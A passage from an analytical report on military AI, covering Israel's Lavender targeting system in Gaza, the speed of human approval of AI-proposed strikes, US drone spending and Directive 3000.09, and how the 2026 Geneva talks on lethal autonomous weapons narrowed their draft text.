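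A random sample of, say, 400 would put the error rate between about 7 and 13 percent, so the sample's size matters less than what the staff counted as correct. If they used "Hamas operative" as loosely as the training data reportedly did, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. A check made at one threshold would also understate the errors once officers lowered it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis for a London defence institute, found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

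No investigation gives an error rate for human analysts doing the same work, so it is not known whether Lavender was less accurate than the officers whose work it took over. B. thought it was better, and told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The only comparison in the Post's report is of a different tool, a program for processing Arabic, which an internal audit found to be less accurate than a human officer.

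A strike could also kill the wrong people when the target was correctly identified but his location was out of date. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. An official familiar with the attack said the man was no longer there and the strike killed two women.

### Whether approval in seconds is control

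The claim that the approval was a formality rests on the officers' own accounts. B. told +972 that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Others said they had been asked to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and were not required to look at the intelligence behind it. The Washington Post reports that at the start of the war the military cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation.

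Senior commanders could not easily compensate for the missing check. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who approved a strike may have believed that an analyst had spent days on the case.

Kingsley reported, citing at least eight officers, that the way Israeli units validated targets varied. Some officers said they confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the Times that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. David Kovar, a specialist in AI and cyber security who has contracts with the US defence department, told The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that the Israelis "really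 weren't putting humans in the loop" to validate targets. That goes too far as a general statement, given the checks some officers described.

Others counter that the analyst's check is one step in a longer process, which ends with a commander who is legally responsible for the attack. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and Gal Dahan, another Israeli academic, call the use of these tools "very preliminary", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then study the recommendations in a "target room". Under the law, a commander must still judge whether the person is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

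This describes who is responsible for a strike, and the software does not change that. But commanders need information to carry out a legal duty to judge. They can weigh 15 civilian deaths against the value of killing a militant only if the target is a militant, and a later review of civilian harm does not test that. If the earlier check covered only the target's sex, nobody in the chain had examined whether he was a militant, which the lawfulness of the attack depended on.

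A person authorised every strike, and officers could stop an attack. But in the units where a man's listing was enough to approve a strike, officers understood very little about why he was on the list, so their control over the choice of target was weak.

People, not software, set the limits on strikes, and they chose loose ones. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, according to Kingsley, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians, and the limit had rarely reached 10.

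The order of events also makes it hard to blame the software for the heavy death toll of the first weeks. In the first five days Israel hit 2,687 targets, half of which the military classed as "power targets", a category that includes high-rise blocks and public buildings. The reported approval to adopt Lavender's lists came more than a week later. One of +972's sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two and then stopped to save bombs. If he is right, the approval came when that campaign was nearly over. But other sources in the same article say Lavender's lists were fed into the tracking software for weeks afterwards. Without the military's strike records, nobody can work out how many people died because Lavender had proposed a name.

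The software and the orders probably reinforced each other. Officers had previously investigated each person at length, so they would have struggled to carry out an order to attack tens of thousands of junior fighters. And a program that can name 37,000 people is of little use to an army that attacks only senior commanders.

### Whether any weapon in Gaza chose its own targets

These investigations mostly describe bombs dropped from aircraft. None describes a drone or gun that selected and attacked a target by itself. Three of +972's sources said that, to save more expensive bombs, the military used only unguided bombs, which have no software to choose a target, against the junior militants whom Lavender had marked.

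Critics of the Israeli military and the military itself agree that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in the war. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says so plainly, and in its 2024 statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF answers "No" to the question of whether it uses AI that independently selects targets to strike in Gaza.

This agreement is reasonable evidence that autonomous weapons did not play a large part, but weaker evidence that nobody ever used one. The investigations were about how intelligence units drew up lists, and their sources, who worked in those units, would not necessarily have known how a small drone attacked in a particular street. The IDF's answer is a general assurance that outsiders cannot check. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, a witness on the ground could not tell a remotely piloted drone from an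 autonomous one. On the published evidence, Gaza is a case of AI targeting but not a confirmed case of autonomous weapons use.

### The strikes on Iran in 2026

The US and Israeli strikes on Iran reportedly involved AI-assisted targeting and hit over 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That is nearly twice Israel's average of about 540 a day over the first five days in Gaza.

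Even if the number is exact, it is poor evidence of what AI did. It counts targets hit, and a target may have been on a list for years before any program processed it, especially if it was hit on the first day of a planned campaign. Israel's bombing of Gaza also began with a list that analysts had prepared before the war, and the pressure for faster methods came when that list ran out. The second or third week would be a better test of the software, because by then planners have to find new targets and the enemy has moved.

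The pace of the strikes also does not show that people approved them in seconds. A hundred planners working ten-hour shifts could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a single day. With months to prepare, they could have spent much longer. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could also have approved the whole list in under six hours, so the first day's strikes are consistent with either long or short reviews.

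To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how many of the targets software had proposed, how many of its proposals officers rejected, and what the officers saw before they decided. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If officers accepted nearly every proposal, either the software was very good or the review was very weak, and checking some of the accepted targets could show which.

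### Outside the Geneva mandate

The talks at the UN weapons convention have been about lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2013, which leaves out most decision-support software. The elements of September 2026 cover only weapons that can attack, which Lavender cannot do. They also exclude attacks in which people determine the specific target and the timing, as the IDF says its commanders do.

The subject is narrow for practical reasons. A weapon is an object that a state can ban, count or modify, but "software that helps people choose targets" could include a spreadsheet of radar sites or a program that translates intercepted calls. Armed forces would be reluctant to discuss such tools in Geneva, since describing them would reveal how their intelligence services work. Some of these tools also reduce harm, such as a map that shows where civilians are still living.

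The narrow subject has a drawback, which Fortune pointed out in its article on Lavender. Much of the coverage of AI in warfare had focused on "Terminator-style" weapons, while Israel had reportedly used a different kind of system. The elements' warning against trusting a machine's output too readily fits B.'s 20 seconds very well, but it applies to the weapons the elements describe and not to a list of names.

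Any state that wanted the instrument to cover more would need all the others to agree. Israel and the United States opposed even the term "human control" in 2021, and both have since reportedly used AI in choosing targets. They have little reason to accept a rule on how long an officer must spend reviewing each person the software proposes as a target.

The omission also affects the rules for weapons that the talks do cover. If a treaty required a person to approve each target, an army could comply by having an operator look at a screen for a few seconds each time. A stricter rule could specify what the person must see and verify before approving. The IDF's written procedures already include a similar rule, which requires an analyst to independently examine the basis for each suggestion. The dispute over Lavender is about whether officers followed those procedures, and a treaty with the same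 wording would not settle such a dispute unless it also required armies to keep records that someone else could inspect.

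## Military spending and policy on autonomous weapons

In April 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Congress for about $54 billion for unmanned systems in fiscal 2027. The office in charge of the money had received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. But the request covers much more than autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was still seeking most of the money in October. Other governments publish far less about their budgets, so the best evidence on China, Russia, Israel and Turkey comes from sales and wreckage.

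### Replicator and its successor

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. She wanted the armed forces to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable drones within 18 to 24 months. Hicks hoped to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships and missiles, and an opinion article in Defense One (2026) describes the programme as a strategic counter to China. The Pentagon used the word "autonomous" loosely for the drones, which included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target, and the Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle that can navigate by itself.

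Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a former defence official said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by then. Several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) the same range. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until a few months earlier, said the goal was on track when he left, as Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract, but these were still on order, and Hicks had promised drones in the field.

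The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Replicator's supporters told the newspaper that its more important task was to change how the Pentagon buys new weapons. A history of the programme for Harvard's Belfer Center similarly calls it a "pathfinder" intended to galvanise change. That may fairly describe what Hicks wanted, but success at this is much harder to check than whether the programme met a numerical target by a set date.

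The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025, and a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), took over its work. Replicator's second phase, which bought defences against small drones, had already moved to another new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401. Defense One blames Replicator's troubles partly on its lack of a permanent home and steady funding.

### What the $54 billion would buy

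The administration requests money for an American weapons programme, Congress appropriates it, and the Pentagon then signs contracts and pays the bills, often over several years. Most of the large figures for drones in 2026 are requests.

DefenseScoop (2026) found in a budget document that DAWG's funding would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. The percentage is correct, but the two sums cover different things. The $225.9 million paid for one office, whereas a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 request covers "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training.

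The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems across the armed forces in fiscal 2026. About $9.4 billion of that was for aircraft, including remotely operated ones. The total request roughly quadrupled, but it nearly tripled without counter-drone weapons, which the Pentagon listed separately in 2026.

C4ISRNET's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion of the 2027 request. The last column is an interpretation of each category.

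| Category | Request | Relation to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | May be armed or unarmed, remotely piloted or autonomous |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | Some may fire without approval for each shot, as the Phalanx gun does |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Supplying troops under threat of attack, probably mostly with unarmed vehicles |
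| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Machines that work together, not necessarily weapons |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | Running the organisation |

Only about 8 percent of the money is in the category with "autonomy" in its name. But that figure is a poor guide to the share of drones that can attack by themselves, because the software and computer can cost very little. Ukraine's guidance modules, for example, cost $50 to $100. The Pentagon could therefore make many drones autonomous without a visible change in its budget.

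Most of the request also depends on a bill that may never pass. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that most of the money would come through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for Task Force 401 in the regular defence spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The committee called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said another reconciliation bill with defence money was "not an option" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*).

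In October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, was still asking for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. C4ISRNET treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion. Given Breaking Defense's account, the two are more likely to be largely the same money, in which case adding them would count most of it twice. The $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) already includes DAWG's $54.6 billion.

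| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | $13.4 billion for autonomy across the armed forces | Up to $54.6 billion under DAWG |
| Approved | $225.9 million for DAWG | $1 billion for DAWG, by a House committee only |
| Spent | No public figure for DAWG | Not applicable at the time of the request |

Some smaller programmes are easier to judge because the armed forces have said how many drones they want. In December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, averaging just under $3,000 each. The purchase would be large by American standards, but Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024.

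### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, a year before states agreed to discuss the subject in Geneva. In an article for War on the Rocks, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon office that later rewrote the directive, calls the original the world's first policy on autonomous weapons and says people misunderstood it. He writes that campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many Pentagon officials believed the directive prohibited them.

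According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control or a human in the loop. An officer who sends a drone to hunt army trucks in a five-kilometre square could therefore comply if he acts with appropriate care and within the laws of war.

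The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, on top of the normal checks for a new weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development begins. A second approval is required before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, such as guns that protect ships from missiles, are exempt.

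Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, developers need a new review if they substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment, or if they make a non-autonomous weapon autonomous. In principle, this covers latent autonomy, because even a small software update that removed the need for an operator's approval would require senior approval twice.

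Outsiders cannot judge how well the review works, and they do not know whether the reviewers have ever refused a weapon. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had been reviewed, and Horowitz, then still in office, said, "we can't comment on any particular weapon systems". The directive also does not cover early scientific and technical research, Horowitz told reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

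At that briefing he presented a new version of the directive, whose changes he called "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He said it came out then because the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. That version remained in force throughout 2025. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its elements. By the end of September the Pentagon had not published a new version, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report.

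Trump's order calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. That wording could justify either a stricter or a looser review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and decides when to strike them. The American review could then cover some of the targeting software that is now outside the Geneva talks. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more limited update.

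Other Pentagon guidance has already moved towards greater autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text suggests that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current tools, while the doctrine passage comes from a chapter on the future.

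In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting the directive's review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would require weapons that operators can supervise and stop, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The investigators in Libya and Gaza lacked such records. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it evidently sees strict rules and wider use as compatible. Congress could still change or drop the proposal.

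The Pentagon may also lack the staff to apply stricter rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are separate from Directive 3000.09. More worrying, the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts. The 2027 budget request would also cut funding for the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds, while the Senate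 committee wants to give that office more work.

### How procurement builds lasting interests

Since 2025 the Pentagon has been building an organisation that would be much harder to dismantle than Replicator, which was easy to close because few people depended on it. In July 2026 Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, an office that reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his planners want the command to start work by 1 October 2027 and intended to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January.

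The new command would have a staff and a commander to argue for its budget every year, but it is not yet certain to take the form Hegseth wants. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires legislation, while National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create it under existing law but may need Congress for the special budget and purchasing powers. The planners have already written that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he has.

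Careers also create commitment, because officers who have built theirs on autonomous units have a personal reason to defend those units. The US Army is expanding its career fields for robotics and has a specialty that lets warrant officers spend their careers teaching soldiers to use robots. Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle has ordered new autonomous units in branches from armour to engineering, and wants several kinds of autonomous equipment in service by fiscal 2028.

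According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon would have up to five years to spend the 2027 money. That would help give manufacturers the steady orders they need to keep production lines open. The drone programme also has some protection if reconciliation fails. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. If it did, it would come to rely on drones for work the conventional weapons had done.

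Exports spread these interests to other countries. Israeli companies set up joint ventures to make loitering munitions in Azerbaijan and India, so restricting these weapons could affect jobs there as well as in Israel. Armies that buy them also need spare parts, training and software updates for years after the sale.

Most of these commitments are to drones in general and would remain workable under a rule that an operator must approve each target. Armies depend on autonomy itself because recruits learn to use a drone's automatic functions much faster than they learn to fly it well. An army that planned its units around hundreds of drones per operator would have to recruit and train many more people before it could comply with the approval rule.

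### China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and Europe

China's public defence budget does not include a figure for autonomous weapons. Its interest in them is long-standing, as it had Israel's Harpy loitering munition by 2002 and now makes its own. American officials often cite Chinese progress when they request funding. They may be right about that progress, but they have an obvious incentive to emphasize it.

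Russia keeps much of its military budget secret, and the best evidence on its autonomous weapons programme is the wreckage in Ukraine. Downed drones have contained Jetson computers, and an unconfirmed 2025 report described daily launches of self-targeting drones. Neither is enough to determine what the programme costs or the share spent on software that selects targets.

For Israel and Turkey, sales are more informative than budgets. Israel owns Israel Aerospace Industries and Turkey owns STM, so each government profits when its company sells loitering munitions abroad. Export contracts show that foreign armies want these weapons, but buyers may want only the cameras and the warhead, and one cannot tell from the price which attack modes the seller has enabled.

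Europe's one spending rule aimed directly at autonomous weapons is in the European Union's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund. It bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes on people, except for some defensive systems. The rule shows that a group of governments can make human control a condition of research funding without waiting for a treaty. But it applies only to the EU fund, and member states can pay for such weapons from their national budgets, which account for most European military spending.

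### War, rivalry or the lack of rules

The American decisions are well enough documented to compare their dates with the wars and the talks.

| Date | US decision | War and talks at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First Directive 3000.09 | A year before the Geneva mandate |
| January 2023 | Directive reissued with minor changes | Eleven months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| August 2023 | Replicator | Three months before the expert group's mandate to draft elements |
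| June and July 2025 | Orders from Trump and Hegseth to buy more drones | Both armies in Ukraine using FPV drones heavily |
| April 2026 | Request for about $54 billion | After the first strikes on Iran |
| September 2026 | Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command | Less than four weeks after the group adopted its elements |

The timing of the spending best matches the war in Ukraine. Replicator and all the larger programs came after February 2022, and Whitney, a Pentagon official, cited Ukraine's ability to fight "at cost and scale" when explaining the 2027 request to DefenseScoop. The fighting in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 had no comparable effect, since almost three years passed before Hicks announced Replicator. The strikes on Iran came too late to explain the 2025 orders, though they may have helped win support for the budget.

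Rivalry with China explains Replicator's purpose. It explains less about the jump in 2026, because American planners had worried about China for many years before they asked for anything on this scale. The war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China probably caused the jump together, the war by showing that cheap drones were effective and the rivalry by giving the Pentagon a reason to want thousands of them.

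Domestic politics also affected drone policy and spending. A new administration issued the drone orders of 2025, which the Department of War's *ESTABLISHMENT OF THE DIRECT REPORTING PORTFOLIO MANAGER FOR UNMANNED SYSTEMS* cites as the basis for its later reorganisation. The total defence request for 2027 was 42 percent larger than the previous year's budget, so some of the drone money may reflect a general wish to spend more on defence.

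The lack of international rules is the weakest explanation for when spending rose, because states had no treaty throughout 2013–2026. After the talks failed in December 2021, no new American programme followed for 20 months. The missing treaty may still have mattered, because planners did not have to design around a binding limit specific to these weapons. Even a two-tier treaty would have left much of the 2027 request untouched, including most of the money for logistics and remotely piloted drones.

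## Whether use in war made a ban harder to reach

Armies used, or were reported to have used, increasingly autonomous weapons throughout the later years of the Geneva talks. These weapons automated different functions, so whether their use made a ban harder to reach depends partly on what the ban would cover.

| Case | What the software did | Who chose the target | Quality of the evidence | Stage of the talks |
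|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Navigation and the final dive | Operators, on the available descriptions | Good on use, poor on how crews behaved | Expert group clarifying the legal framework |
| Libya, 2020 | Possibly target selection | Unknown | Weak: one UN report, with no source linked to the key claim | The same; the report made news six months before the Sixth Review Conference |
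| Ukraine, terminal guidance, from 2023 | The last part of the attack | Operators | Strong | Mandate to draft elements from November 2023 |
| Ukraine and Russia, self-targeting drones, 2025–2026 | Selection within an area that people set | Software, reportedly | Moderate: a Ukrainian minister's admission and officials' account of Russian code | Last two years of drafting |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Proposing people and buildings to attack | Officers, sometimes after a very short check | Strong on use of the software, disputed on the checks | War began a month before the drafting mandate |
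| Iran, 2026 | Helping to identify targets | People, according to the Pentagon | Weak on what the software contributed | Last year of drafting |

The evidence is stronger for cases where people still chose the target than for cases where software may have done so. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield when they renewed their appeal for rules on 25 August 2026. Activists quoted in WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in a few instances but not widely.

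Larger counts of autonomous weapons are usually based on what the weapons can do. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, for example, cites a count of some 3,000 Russian Veter drones sent to Ukraine that are "capable of autonomously detecting and engaging targets", but this does not show that 3,000 drones chose their own targets. If use in war has made a ban harder to reach, it was mostly the use of weapons that are just short of autonomous.

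### One draft prohibition and four systems

The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon system if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The clause became paragraph 32 of the July 2026 draft, and Turkey's delegate still cited that paragraph on the last day of the talks.

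The clause applies only to weapons that meet the draft's definition, meaning those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still meets the definition if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand.

The Harpy meets this definition, because its crew enters a set of radar frequencies and its software picks the radar. Whether the prohibition applies depends on where the crew sends it. They can foresee that it will destroy an air-defence radar and little else over a desert front with no settlements, but over a city they cannot know what will be next to the radar when the Harpy dives several hours later. The clause would probably forbid the attack on the city, but the army could keep its Harpys.

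Whether the prohibition would have covered the Kargu-2 attacks in Libya depends on software and settings that nobody outside the chain of command has seen, so an investigator would have no way to find out. If an operator picked out each truck, the attack probably fell outside the definition. If the munition searched for people by itself along a road full of retreating soldiers, it met the definition, and the prohibition would apply unless the crew could ensure that the munition spared the wounded and those trying to surrender.

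A Hornet-type drone that picks out military trucks on a supply road also falls under the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, addressed this kind of case on 4 September 2026 by distinguishing a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Only an attack on the former falls outside the definition, and "military trucks on this road" is a class. Whether the prohibition applied would then depend on how many civilian lorries use the road and how often the software mistakes one for a military truck. Ukraine has not published that error rate, so outsiders could not challenge a claim that its drones comply.

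Lavender is outside the definition because it produces names and has no weapon attached. The same is true of the Anthropic chatbot that reportedly helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* repeats that finding from the Washington Post.

The clause would thus forbid some attacks with three of these systems and none with Lavender, but all four could stay in service. It also adds little to existing law. The ICRC supports the clause but says it puts into practice humanitarian law's existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

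### How practice can set a standard

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists who study military AI, have made the fullest case that use matters even without formal approval. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) and a later book, they argue that international norms come from what armed forces repeatedly do as well as from what diplomats agree in public.

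Repeated use can make a practice seem acceptable without anyone explicitly deciding that it is, a process called normalisation. Suppose an army buys a weapon that gives its operator ten seconds to veto a strike, then trains its crews and writes its manuals accordingly. If no scandal follows, the engineers of the next weapon start from ten seconds, and an officer who asks for a minute has to explain why. After a few rounds of this, people in the profession regard ten seconds as adequate human control, although no parliament or conference has discussed it. Delegates in Geneva could then end up writing down a standard that armies had already set.

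The main evidence for this comes from air defence. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and found that, over several decades, automation had turned their operators into supervisors. A supervisor can correct a machine only if she understands how it reaches its results, knows what is happening in the sky and has time to question what the screen shows. Bode and Watts concluded that crews often could not meet those conditions.

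Two accidents show how such control can fail. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew accepted the classification. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew believed it was descending towards them. The second case suggests that more human involvement does not always make a weapon safer.

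The air-defence study is good evidence that human control became limited in one branch of warfare. It is weaker evidence that the same standard spreads to others, because operators must decide within seconds how to respond to an incoming missile but usually have longer to decide whether to strike a truck on a road. But US Directive 3000.09, the European Defence Fund's spending rule and the ICRC's proposals do reflect air-defence practice, since all three make some allowance for defensive systems.

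The talks also moved towards accepting control that people exercise in advance. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether "context-appropriate human judgement and control" might sometimes come earlier, before the system selects a target. The December 2025 draft used that phrase, which is broad enough to cover an officer who chooses an area and a type of truck an hour before the strike.

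### Use without acceptance

An army can use a weapon that other states do not accept, and can do so without admitting it. Customary international law depends on both what states do and what they believe the law allows. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, it tends to confirm the rule. Some governments used chemical weapons after 1925, but this did not make the weapons acceptable, and most of those governments denied using them.

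STM, the IDF and Ukraine's defence ministry are among those who have said that people still decide whether to attack. These denials suggest that governments and manufacturers expect some harm from admitting that a machine chose whom to attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has by contrast spoken openly about testing a drone that chooses its own targets.

This is a strong objection to any claim that use has already made autonomous weapons lawful or generally accepted. It is weaker against Bode and Huelss's argument about what professionals come to treat as normal. An army can deny that machines choose targets while its officers approve names in 20 seconds, and the denial may help the practice continue by keeping it out of public debate. There is also no specific rule on autonomous weapons yet for the denials to confirm, whereas there was one on chemical weapons.

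The evidence is mixed on whether growing use lowered the standard generally. If it had, later drafts should demand less of people than earlier ones. In 2021 the group could not agree even on the term "human control". In September 2026, after five more years of war and spending, every participating state accepted a text that requires control and human judgement. On the same day, Turkey stated for the record that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Turkey's statement and in den Bosch's later summary attach it only to judgement.

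Use in war therefore seems to have affected what the words mean more than whether states would accept them. It also cannot explain why the major military powers initially resisted binding rules, since several did so before the wars of 2020.

### Definitions that spare existing weapons

A state can protect a weapon it owns from a ban by keeping it outside the definition of autonomous weapons, which attracts less attention than defending the weapon. In the final week of the September talks, the group considered proposals to define autonomous weapons by their intended purpose or primary function. Under such a definition, a manufacturer could say that its loitering munition was designed for use by an operator, even if the software also had a mode that needs no operator.

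The group did not adopt those proposals. In den Bosch said the words "is capable of" govern the definition and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", so an autonomous function is relevant even when it is dormant. But the December draft also allowed certain types of systems to be excluded later, and Turkey stressed that the final characterisation was without prejudice to future understandings. States could still exempt existing weapons when they write the instrument.

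The reported American and Russian edits of September 2026 narrowed the rules rather than the definition. According to IANS's summary of the Washington Post report, diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. UN cameras were off and civil society observers had been asked to leave. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. Neither government responded to its questions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) separately names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

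Readers can check much of this against the drafts. The UN's disarmament office lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, before the final report (UNODA 2026). The table compares the December draft with the outcome and with the July draft as the ICRC and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
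| Systems must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Absent in those words | Included | Removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Law that human control must serve | International law, especially humanitarian law | The same | Humanitarian law only |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Included | Included | Removed |
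| Use only against military objects | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Human control and judgement | Included | Included | Kept |

The United States and Russia did not make all of these cuts in the last 15 hours. The limit to military objects had been removed by July. In den Bosch himself removed the paragraph on manufacture on 3 September, a day before the final session. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia, whose troops had faced Azerbaijan's Harops in 2020, said it would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons are diverted.

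The requirement for predictable and reliable weapons, deleted on the final day, was also recent. It was not in the December draft in those words, and the group had added it within the previous nine months. Deleting it was still a real loss and mainly helps the newer weapons, because a Phalanx gun could meet such a requirement far more easily than a drone that relies on machine learning.

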